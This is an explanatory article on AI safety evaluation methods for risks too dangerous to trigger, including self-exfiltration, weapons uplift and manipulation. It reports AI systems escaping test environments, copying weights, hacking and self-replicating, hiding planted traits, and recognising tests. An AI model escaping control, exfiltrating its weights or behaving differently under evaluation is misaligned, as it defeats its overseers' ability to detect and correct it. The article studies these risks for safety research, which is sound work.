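# Measuring AI dangers that cannot safely be triggered in a test

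## Why can some AI risks not be tested by letting them happen?

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers, government institutes and outside researchers run on AI models to find out what harm the models could do or help people do. Most cover large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents built on them that can run commands, use websites and operate other software with little supervision. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

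Many AI risks can be tested directly. To find out whether a model will explain how to build a bomb, an evaluator can ask it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that one system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after its release, but a tester who had thought of Morse code could have found it in a minute without hurting anyone, since the instructions would only have appeared on a screen.

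The most informative way to learn whether a model can escape from its developer's computers, or guide a novice to a working biological weapon, is to let it try under real conditions, but if it succeeds, the test has caused the harm it was meant to assess. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that in experiments with people, measuring how well someone performs a truly dangerous task raises ethical and security problems. Researchers therefore have to use safe tasks that resemble it, and performance on those does not always predict what happens in the real world.

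The *target behaviour* of a test is the harmful act whose likelihood or feasibility an evaluator wants to establish. A good test should come close to this behaviour, but safety requires staying away from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments Technical Report* (2025), published by an industry consortium, recommends that designers of simulated threats "balance representative test conditions with appropriate safety safeguards". This is sensible advice, but it implies that designers cannot fully achieve both.

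### Which part of each behaviour is off limits

Three target behaviours show the problem most clearly: a model copying itself out of its developer's control, a person making a biological or chemical weapon with a model's help, and a model manipulating people on a large scale. Evaluators can test much of each one, but certain parts cannot be tested by letting them happen, and those parts differ from case to case.

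*Self-exfiltration* means that a model copies its own weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to a computer outside its developer's control. Evaluators can safely watch a model search for files, set up a server in a mock cloud, or even copy data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which a model moved to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own weights. Evaluators cannot let a model do this with its real weights and a real outside machine, because the act may be irreversible. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An escaped copy could make further copies before anyone noticed the first.

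The steps leading up to a disaster can also hurt outsiders. A model that breaks into a company's server to find somewhere to run has carried out a real intrusion against people who never agreed to take part, and unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in most countries. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, this happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of an isolated cybersecurity test and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a worse problem in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a powerful model has harmful aims, just training it and using it inside the company could lead to loss of control, so a developer might trigger the danger without ever deciding to test for it.

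Tests of whether AI can help develop weapons cannot include producing the dangerous agent, buying regulated materials or releasing the agent. Even a laboratory accident can harm people far away. Bengio and colleagues explain that even studying AI assistance in weapons development, or publishing such a study, risks unintentionally violating national security laws or the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. Researchers can still do written work and harmless laboratory work, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising pharmaceuticals.

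Publishing test results can also be dangerous. A full account of which step stopped the novices, and which advice from the model got them past it, would help someone who wanted to cause harm. Specialists call this an information hazard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* raises the same concern about methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model, which could be sensitive to share even among people who want to make it safer. Evaluators therefore report some biological and chemical results in little detail and withhold others entirely, so outsiders cannot check the missing information.

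Universities and hospitals have review boards that check, before an experiment on people begins, that the risks are acceptable and that participants understand what they are agreeing to. In the United States, AI researchers without federal funding may not need this approval, though *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that they seek it anyway. A board would be very unlikely to approve a trial in which novices make a dangerous pathogen, because participants could be infected and those who succeeded would then know how to make it.

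Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Testing it runs into research ethics even sooner, because participants who give fully informed consent know what is coming, which makes them less suitable for the test. Researchers can partly get around this with small deceptions that they explain afterwards, but they cannot ethically trick unwitting people out of their savings, or turn them against a vaccine, to measure how well a model manipulates.

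Even with perfect consent, an experiment could not match the scale at which people use AI. The largest experiment in the sample that Bengio and colleagues tabulate had 76,977 participants. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users when they wrote, about 9,000 for each participant. Adding participants would not be enough, because some of the relevant conditions exist only in a whole society, where distributing content often costs more than producing it and rival messages compete with it. A test of whether AI wears away a country's trust in its sources of information would also have no identical country to use as a control group.

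### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone pushes it, while its *propensity* is what it tends to do unprompted. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without anyone explicitly teaching them and that conflict with a model's intended use or safety standards. A model may be able to write a convincing scam letter but never do so unprompted. Harm also depends on what the model can access. A customer-service chatbot with no access to cloud computers has fewer chances to copy itself than an agent that administers them, whatever their propensities.

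How much a model's capabilities and tendencies each matter depends on the risk. In the weapon case, a person supplies the intention, so the risk depends mostly on the model's capabilities. Self-exfiltration requires both the capability and the tendency, unless someone instructs the model to escape. A criminal can order a model to manipulate people, or the model can learn to do so because its training rewarded answers that people liked.

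A model's measured capability depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort evaluators make to draw out its full ability through better prompts, tools, extra training or the removal of safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it succeeded in 71% of cases with a single attempt and 100% with several. The first result had understated the success rate the model could reach by a factor of at least fourteen.

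Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. Attackers may find prompts that get past the refusals, or remove them with further training if they obtain the model's weights. Evaluators therefore often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusals, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing a version with almost no safety refusals, using the highest system settings and the best supporting software available. The policy still describes the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

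A lower bound on a model's abilities is more useful for some risks than for others. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at finding what a model can do, which is a difficult but clear standard. A model acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

Thorough elicitation makes testing more dangerous, because the version of a model that best reveals what it can do has the least to stop it from doing harm during the test. That version is also a poor guide to propensity, since the public will use a different one.

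### Five substitutes

Evaluators use several methods to approach a target behaviour without triggering it. A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment that should keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. A *cyber range* is a sandbox that contains a simulated computer network for an agent to attack. A *proxy task* is a harmless task that evaluators use in place of the target behaviour because they think it needs the same abilities, though that assumption needs evidence. A *precursor evaluation* tests for an ability that evaluators expect a model to need before the target behaviour becomes possible.

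Researchers can test deception and persuasion with a *simulated victim*, a program, usually another language model, that plays the person the tested model tries to fool or persuade. They can also use a *honeypot*, a staged situation that gives a model an apparent chance to misbehave, to see whether it does. Honeypot results are harder to interpret because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. A model may behave well in a honeypot because it has good propensities or because it recognized the test.

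The *uplift trial* puts people back in. It compares people with and without access to a model on the same task. *Uplift* is how much better they do with the model than with the other resources they already have, such as a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

If 2 in 100 people succeed without the model and 10 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift ratio U is 5. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

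| Substitute | What stays real | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The model's actions: commands, file transfers, attack code | The open internet, other people's accounts and servers, and the staff who defend them |
| Proxy task | The skills and, in a laboratory, the physical work | The dangerous product and the regulated materials |
| Simulated victim | The model's words and tactics across a conversation | A person with beliefs, money and something to lose |
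| Honeypot | The model's choice, when nobody has told it to misbehave | The opportunity and its consequences |
| Uplift trial | People, their mistakes and the help they get from the model | The attacker (by a volunteer) and the harmful act (by a proxy task) |

In practice, evaluators combine testing methods. A honeypot usually sits inside a sandbox, and participants in an uplift trial need a proxy task to work on.

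Removing the dangerous parts of a task makes a test safe, but it also removes much of the difficulty. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, in controlled environments. The institute still thought the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The difference between test and real conditions matters for reassuring results too. In an example from *AI Sandboxes* (2026), someone infers from an agent's high scores with sandboxed tools that it will operate safely on real accounts, but has no evidence that permission controls would contain its authority over those accounts.

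### What a direct measurement would look like

In 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti sketched a hypothetical "gold standard" test for biological weapons, which illustrates how close a test could get to the real danger with unlimited money and time. He was dissatisfied with existing tests because a model could pass one after another while decision-makers still argued about whether it was dangerous.

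One proposal is a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000 and the use of a secure laboratory equipped like one in a garage. They would have perhaps three months to find and adapt a protocol, buy the equipment, pass suppliers' customer checks, and learn the hand skills that people can't learn from reading. Anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment. With a hundred people in each group, the participants' budgets alone would come to $10 million.

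This would measure far more than a written exam does, because a participant who knew the right answer but contaminated the sample would fail. But the virus would still have to be relatively harmless. Righetti suggests using a version known to be defective, which at worst would cause mild, treatable symptoms, and having an expert watch who can step in. He would also have a trusted team working with law enforcement, rather than the participants, carry out some of the most dangerous steps, such as thinking up harmful designs or evading DNA suppliers' screening.

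The most direct test available is still an uplift trial that uses a proxy task. Success with a mild virus would not show whether the same people could assemble smallpox, which has a more fragile genome and demands more skill. The trial would also stop before anyone planned or carried out an attack. Someone would then have to interpret the result. Righetti asks whether a 5% success rate would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. If most people in both groups succeeded, U would be close to 1 and the model would look harmless, even though such widespread success would be much more alarming.

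## What must be true for a harmless test to predict a harmful act?

Whenever evaluators test a safe proxy task instead of a dangerous target behaviour, they have to infer from the proxy whether the model would show the target behaviour. That inference holds only if the two are related in the right way, and a reassuring result requires a different relation from an alarming one.

Evaluators run a *rule-out* test to show that a danger is absent. Suppose they worry about self-exfiltration and use a proxy task in which a model has to set up a rented server. If the proxy task is *necessary* for the target behaviour, meaning that no model can escape without setting up a server, then a model that fails the task can't escape. Passing proves much less, because a model that can set up a server might still be unable to find its own weights or get them past the company's network controls.

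To show that a danger is present, evaluators run a *rule-in* test, which needs a *sufficient* proxy task, meaning that any model that passes it must also be capable of the target behaviour. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls such a test "sound" and shows that raising the pass mark keeps it sound. Making a test harder therefore makes a rule-in more trustworthy, but it weakens a rule-out, because a model may fail a very hard proxy task that requires more than the target behaviour does and still manage the target behaviour.

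An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger should prefer an easy proxy that a dangerous model would clearly have to pass, such as writing a short working program. But capable models pass easy proxies, and a pass doesn't rule out the danger. Evaluators then have to use harder tasks, where it is less clear that a dangerous model would have to succeed.

A model can also fail a proxy task that it is able to do, or pass one without doing what the evaluator intended, so its score can misstate its abilities. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the step-by-step records that agents leave during tests. It reports that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, had understated agents' performance by nearly 50%. It also cites evidence that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions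 that pass SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test.

### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

Most safety evaluations try to rule out dangerous capabilities. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and treat the model as safe if it can't. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind this reasoning. Besides good elicitation, developers assume *threat coverage*, meaning that evaluators have thought of every way the model could do serious harm, and *proxy task validity*, meaning that a model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task some other way.

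Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify both assumptions for misuse, but not for a model acting on its own, because such a model might find a route no human had considered or succeed without a skill a human would need.

"Declare and Justify" argues that regulators should make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and should halt development where the justification falls short. It also argues that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so its rule would stop much current work. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the halt, because outsiders can't check an assumption that nobody has written down.

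In 2025, Google DeepMind wrote down its assumptions about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It did so in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The company argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness* to cause severe harm. A model has situational awareness if it knows what it is and how people are using it, and can act on that knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, so the company concluded that it was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. This rule-out logic works only if the abilities are necessary for the harm and the test tasks are necessary for the abilities.

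Six outside reviewers then spent about four months of combined working time on the argument, with little input from the company. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the argument as unusually explicit but find problems with its threat coverage and proxy validity.

To check threat coverage, the reviewers looked for ways a model could cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness. In one scenario, a researcher tests an agent in a badly configured sandbox with a privileged account and an open internet connection. The agent collects credentials, sends them out and establishes a foothold beyond the company's control. It would need skill in hacking and long-range planning, while stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't essential. The reviewers also cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software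 update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers although nobody was hiding anything.

An accident like that isn't scheming, so it doesn't refute the narrower argument in the body of DeepMind's paper, but it does count against the headline claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. A manager who read only that claim would think the tests had covered far more than they did.

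The findings on proxy validity are more damaging. In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. The reviewers therefore count the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model that was bad at spotting configuration problems would fail nine of them, whatever else it understood about its situation.

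A model could also fail because it gave up early, handled the tools badly, or understood its situation and chose not to act, perhaps because it recognized that it was being tested. Most of the tests ran in a single session, so they would miss any awareness that a model built up from memory across several sessions. The stealth tests had similar weaknesses, and only two of the five gave the company's claim much support.

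The reviewers conclude that the results are moderate evidence that the model doesn't reliably do what these particular tests require, but weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. These are judgements, and the reviewers declined to put numbers on them. They had also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of a company assessing its own product. The overlap between the tests is harder to dispute, since DeepMind released them and anyone can compare them.

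### Why precursors need a map that nobody has tested

Developers also want warning about models they haven't built yet, and precursor evaluations are supposed to provide it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends a standard industry-wide list of precursor abilities, arranged in causal order from basic skills to the most dangerous abilities.

A list of this kind is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each ability to the abilities that depend on it. For self-exfiltration, the arrows might run from writing scripts to operating cloud servers, then to moving very large files unnoticed, then to escape. Each arrow is a claim about how abilities develop in AI models. Researchers can check the early arrows on existing models, but nobody has observed the last one, because it ends in the escape they are trying to prevent.

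Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways in which a precursor could fail to warn of a dangerous ability. The gap between the two might be so small that a model crosses it between two scheduled tests. The two might also appear together because both depend on something else, such as a general improvement in planning. The precursor would then give no warning, even though it is perfectly correlated with the danger. Or a model might reach the dangerous ability without the precursor at all. Some precursors do seem likely to come first. For example, Barnett and Thiergart say a model will probably manage basic programming before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls it unclear whether precursors will always come before dangerous abilities and predict them.

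Evaluators have good reason to prefer tests that are close to the target behaviour, because each link between the test and the danger adds doubt. If there are four links and an evaluator is 90% sure that each one holds, they can be only about 66% sure that all four hold, assuming the doubts are independent. With only one link, they would be 90% sure.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an example of a test that is far too unlike the situation it is meant to predict. A questionnaire tells a model that a new version will replace it tomorrow, mentions that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent working inside a company would instead see colleagues arranging lunch, an email about a software upgrade and a folder of deployment files, and would have to work out what these meant and what it could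 do about them. It would also act through a series of commands rather than answer yes or no. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, but a developer who wants to rely on the questionnaire should have to show that the answers match the behaviour.

### Adding up the steps

A common compromise is to split a dangerous task into steps, each of which may be harmless by itself, and test them separately. Evaluators can start a model from a prepared position at each step, so they learn something about the later steps even if it always gets stuck on an early one. But combining the results to predict performance on the whole task is harder than it seems.

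Suppose a task has five steps, and a model passes each of them 80% of the time when evaluators test it alone. If success at one step has no bearing on success at the others, the chance of completing all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33%

The step scores do not show that the steps are independent, however. Imagine 100 attempts at the whole task, with each step going wrong in 20 of them. The answer depends on whether these are the same 20 attempts:

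| Where the failures fall | Attempts that succeed from start to finish |
|---|---|
| The same 20 attempts go wrong at every step | 80 |
| Failures at different steps are independent | about 33 |
| Each step goes wrong in a different 20 attempts | 0 |

The step scores alone are consistent with any overall success rate from 0% to 80%. There are reasons to expect the true rate to differ from 33% in either direction. If a model fails mainly because it has misunderstood the whole job, its failures will bunch together in the same attempts, and it will succeed more than 33% of the time. Probabilistic risk models, which combine estimates for single steps into an overall risk, have to assume something about how failures at different steps are related.

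Even the range of 0% to 80% assumes that each step goes as well in the full task as it did alone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker "transport assumption", that a model does no better at any step in real use than it did from the prepared position. Testing the steps separately can't check this. A model might do better in the full task because it learned something useful in earlier steps, or worse because its earlier work created problems.

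A model's chance of completing a task also depends on how many attempts it gets and how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four steps, and the model can make 100 attempts in total, each at a single step with a 1% chance of success. If every failure sends it back to the first step, its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps the steps it has passed, the chance is about 1.8%. A hacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the higher figure will often be closer to the truth.

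Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that has failed every test. If it fails ten times out of ten at each of four steps, they can certify, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The same results support that limit for up to 169 tries if failures send the model back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress.

### What a clean record allows

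Tests of propensity produce a different kind of reassuring result, in which evaluators run a model many times and nothing bad happens. Suppose they have 122 clean runs. The true rate of bad events could still be above zero, and the usual way to set an upper limit is to ask how high the rate could be before 122 clean runs became surprising. If the chance of a bad event is *p* per run, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 122 times. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

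*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/122) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives a general formula for the upper bound on the rate after N clean runs, which is 1 − δ^(1/N) at confidence 1 − δ. Any rate above 2.4% would produce 122 clean runs less than 5% of the time, so evaluators who see 122 clean runs can rule out those rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

A limit of 2.4% still allows many failures when a model is widely used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At a rate of 2.4%, a million uses would produce about 24,000 bad events. The 122 clean runs are compatible with that number, but also with zero. To show with the same confidence that a million uses would produce no more than one bad event on average, evaluators would need about three million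 clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If all 122 used slight variations of one scenario, they would show little about any other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that even a test whose questions match real use exactly can miss failures, because users will ask far more questions than the test includes. It proposes measuring how close a model comes to failing on each question and extrapolating from the worst scores. This could greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but evaluators have to trust that the trend continues beyond anything they have seen.

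The problem is worst when evaluators run each task only once. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the most capable model measured caused irreversible damage on one task, but a single run missed it 84% of the time. Even with ten independent runs, evaluators would miss it about 17% of the time.

For systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the same arithmetic, showing this by testing would take about three billion runs without a failure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that no known method can show that failure is this unlikely through *black-box* testing alone, in which evaluators see what a system does but not how it works inside. Engineers in other industries also use evidence about how a system was designed and built and how it has performed in use. AI developers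 can gather some of this evidence too, but they understand how their models work far less well than an aircraft maker understands a wing.

A clean record may also mean only that a model couldn't misbehave. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports tests of agents that operate mobile phones. When researchers took away the screenshots the agents relied on, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of cases in which the agents failed to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Viewed alone, the drop in unsafe actions would look like an improvement in safety.

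*V³AST-Bench* (2026) deals with this by pairing each of 212 risky tasks with a "capability twin", a harmless task with the same workflow. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completes its twin in all four runs. Most propensity tests would benefit from this check. It doesn't work for a behaviour such as a real escape, because no harmless task includes every part of the workflow.

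### Checking a proxy against an outcome that nobody has seen

In other fields, people test a proxy by comparing it with the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank can check whether customers with low credit scores were more likely to default, and a university can check whether students with high entrance exam scores went on to earn better grades. If the proxy predicts badly, they change it.

Evaluators of dangerous AI behaviour can't validate a proxy against real outcomes, because they don't have a collection of models that escaped and models that tried but failed, or of people who built a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. By the time they had enough such cases, the harm the proxy was meant to help prevent would already have happened. This is the central difficulty with every proxy, and it helps explain why *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judged in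 2025 that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

One remedy, proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues, is to measure how similar tasks are. They would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering the thinking it demands, the knowledge and resources it needs, and its risks, then use a formula to calculate a similarity score for any two tasks. Researchers would measure the uplift ratio on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be before results on one predict results on the other.

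Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should reach an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 on similar tasks before anyone applies its results to a more distant one. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that predictions account for, and "out-of-sample" means that researchers calculate it on cases they did not use to build the predictions. The threshold is low, because an R² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the typical error is only about 13% smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. In their appendix, they set an even lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

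Their worked example shows how much validation the method still needs. The proxy task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target task is to write a plan for acquiring biological materials that could have harmful uses. The similarity score is 0.78, which they convert into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They say they assumed the values behind this conversion for illustration. With the same values, a proxy with a similarity score of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid.

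Of the 18 numbers in the example, 14 describe thinking, knowledge and resources, and the two tasks never differ by more than 0.2 on these. They differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four that describe risk, such as how reversible the result is and how far it could spread. This is expected, because researchers choose a proxy task because it is harmless. If danger itself changes how people perform, by making them work in secret or avoid suppliers' checks, then the proxy differs most from the target on features that affect performance.

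The method also faces the central difficulty, because validating a proxy requires measuring uplift on the target task. In the worked example this is possible only because the "target" is a written plan, which is itself a proxy for obtaining the materials. Researchers could use the method to learn how well one safe task predicts another, but they would still have to extrapolate to the dangerous one. The method would be more useful for rejecting proxies. If a laboratory exercise can't predict how well people do at a similar and equally harmless exercise, there is little reason to think it predicts weapon-making.

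Another remedy is the *positive control*. A medical laboratory checks a test for a disease by running it on a sample known to contain the disease. Similarly, AI researchers can train a bad trait into a model and see whether a safety test catches it. The trained-in trait takes the place of the missing outcome.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden traits, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of deferring to users, and trained them not to admit to the trait. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its trait. With ordinary conversation alone, its guesses included the right one in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which fed the model a wide range of text to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

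The investigator was told that the model had a planted trait and was allowed ten guesses, advantages that an auditor of an ordinary model would lack. It still missed the trait in 42% of investigations with the best tool, a rate that could be measured only because the planted traits served as positive controls. A real audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

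The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the trait. When they trained a model on documents describing its behaviour, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they trained it on examples of the behaviour, the tool brought only modest gains, which largely disappeared in the models trained most strongly against confessing. A trait that arose by accident during a company's normal training might be easier or harder to find than either kind, so we can't assume that the detection rate for planted traits applies to natural ones.

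Researchers have to check the controls as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set standards in advance for 13 AuditBench models. Each had to show its trait in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven of the 13 passed. If a safety test finds nothing in one of the other six, the test may have missed the trait, or the trait may hardly have been there.

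Positive controls work better for tests of propensities than for tests of capabilities. Researchers can give a model a secret loyalty to a country and keep the model in a laboratory, where it does little harm. To make a positive control for a test of weapon-making ability, they would have to build a model that could help someone make a weapon, and then keep anyone from stealing it.

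## What does a sandboxed test of self-exfiltration measure, and what does it leave out?

Self-exfiltration takes place entirely on computers, so evaluators can reproduce nearly all of it in a sandbox. They divide the escape into steps and replace anything in each step that could cause harm.

To escape, a model would first have to reach its own weights and move them out of the developer's network. It would then have to pay for or break into a computer powerful enough to run them, and get a copy working there. Throughout, it would have to keep the developer and the computer's owner from noticing. If the copies can make more copies, researchers call this *self-replication*. Many tests cover parts of both self-exfiltration and self-replication.

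| Stage | What a test can safely include | What it swaps for a dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Searching for files, breaking out of a weak container | The developer's model servers, and the model's own weights (by those of a small or public model) |
| Moving them out | Copying a large file from one machine to another | The developer's network, with its limits and alarms |
| Obtaining computing power and money | Opening an account, ordering a server, hacking a machine set up for the purpose | The cloud company, the bank, their identity checks, real money and strangers' computers |
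| Running a copy | Installing software and starting a model that answers questions | The specialised hardware that the largest models need |
| Staying undetected | Keeping a copy running after a restart | The people and programs that would look for it |

A test that copies a small model's weights at full speed leaves out much of the difficulty of moving a large model out of a data centre. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that someone stealing a model has to send out far more data than someone stealing customer records, and that part of a model is worth much less than the whole. A public model that researchers used as a dummy in 2026 took up about 119 gigabytes. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, moving that model would take about 33 hours. Moving a trillion-parameter model stored in the same way would take about eleven days,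 leaving that long for someone to notice the transfer.

Evaluators can replace an outside company's service with a *mock service*, a program that accepts the same commands as the real service and responds as if it had carried them out. A mock cloud provider can open an account, take play money and report that a server is running when none exists.

Mock services are common in tests of other agent behaviour. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from Singapore, the UK and elsewhere used only synthetic tools to test agents for fraud and leaks of private data. They accepted some loss of realism so that the agents couldn't affect anyone outside the test. Some of the public tests they adapted used a language model to generate the tools' replies during the test. This is flexible, but the same action can get a different reply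 each time, so the institutes wrote the tools by hand instead.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) replaced every outside connection with a local stand-in that gives fixed replies and records what the agent tried to do. The same design would let an evaluator watch a model order a server under a false name without involving a real company. The record would show what the model attempted, but not whether it would have worked, because the test's designer decides what a mock identity check accepts.

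### Testing the stages one at a time

RepliBench, which AISI released in 2025, is the best-known set of self-replication tests. Its 20 task families cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and keeping the copy running. In some tasks, a model has to pass identity checks for financial services or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success rose from under 5% to over 60% between the best model of early 2023 and the two best of summer 2025. That finding covers 11 of the 20 families.

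A score of 60% on these tasks does not mean a 60% chance of escape, because a model can score that high overall while nearly always failing at a step that escape requires. The strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and they struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and keep their access to it.

Another common way of scoring these tests gives a more alarming picture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when evaluators gave it ten tries at each task and counted one success as enough. If the tries are independent, a model needs to succeed in only about 7% of them to have an even chance of at least one success in ten:

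1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5

The ten-try score is more relevant if a model can fail unnoticed and try again, but the single-try rate matters more for a stage where the first failure would set off an alarm, such as moving the weights past a security team. RepliBench can't show at which stages a failure would go unnoticed, because its sandbox has no defenders.

AISI doubted that these models would succeed in real-world conditions because its tasks simplify the real actions, and a model outside the test would have to complete several of those actions in a row undetected. That judgement was reasonable for the models AISI had tested, but they were all released by the end of October 2025, so it gives no reassurance about models released in 2026.

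The rise in scores is easier to interpret than any single score. AISI simplified the tasks in the same way for every model, so the simplifications can't explain why later models did better.

### Joining the stages together

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent one computer and the address of another, which ran a web application with a planted flaw. In each run, the agent had to complete the whole sequence of breaking into the second computer, installing a model there and getting it to answer questions. The percentages below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

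| Model | Took control of the second computer | Moved the weights there | Started the copy | Copy answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (small, publicly available) | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did.

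All three Claude models broke in almost every time, so the planted flaw was too easy to reveal differences in their ability to break in. The improvement from 6% to 81% came from getting better at moving a very large file and setting up the software to run it, which is ordinary system administration. This part of the test is fairly realistic, because installing a model on a hacked computer is much like installing it on a rented one.

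The 81% figure is much weaker evidence about whether Opus 4.6 could steal its own weights. The weights of the Claude and GPT models are on their developers' servers, where the agents in this test couldn't reach them. The researchers therefore had each agent copy the weights of a public model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which the agent only had to find in a folder on its own computer.

In some successful runs, the agents didn't copy that folder. They noticed that the same weights were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded them from there. Opus 4.6 did this most often. It is a sensible way to finish the task, but it skips the step of getting past the protections on a secret model's weights. Opus 4.6 would face that step with its own weights, which no such site offers. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, but nobody was guarding those because anyone could already download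 them.

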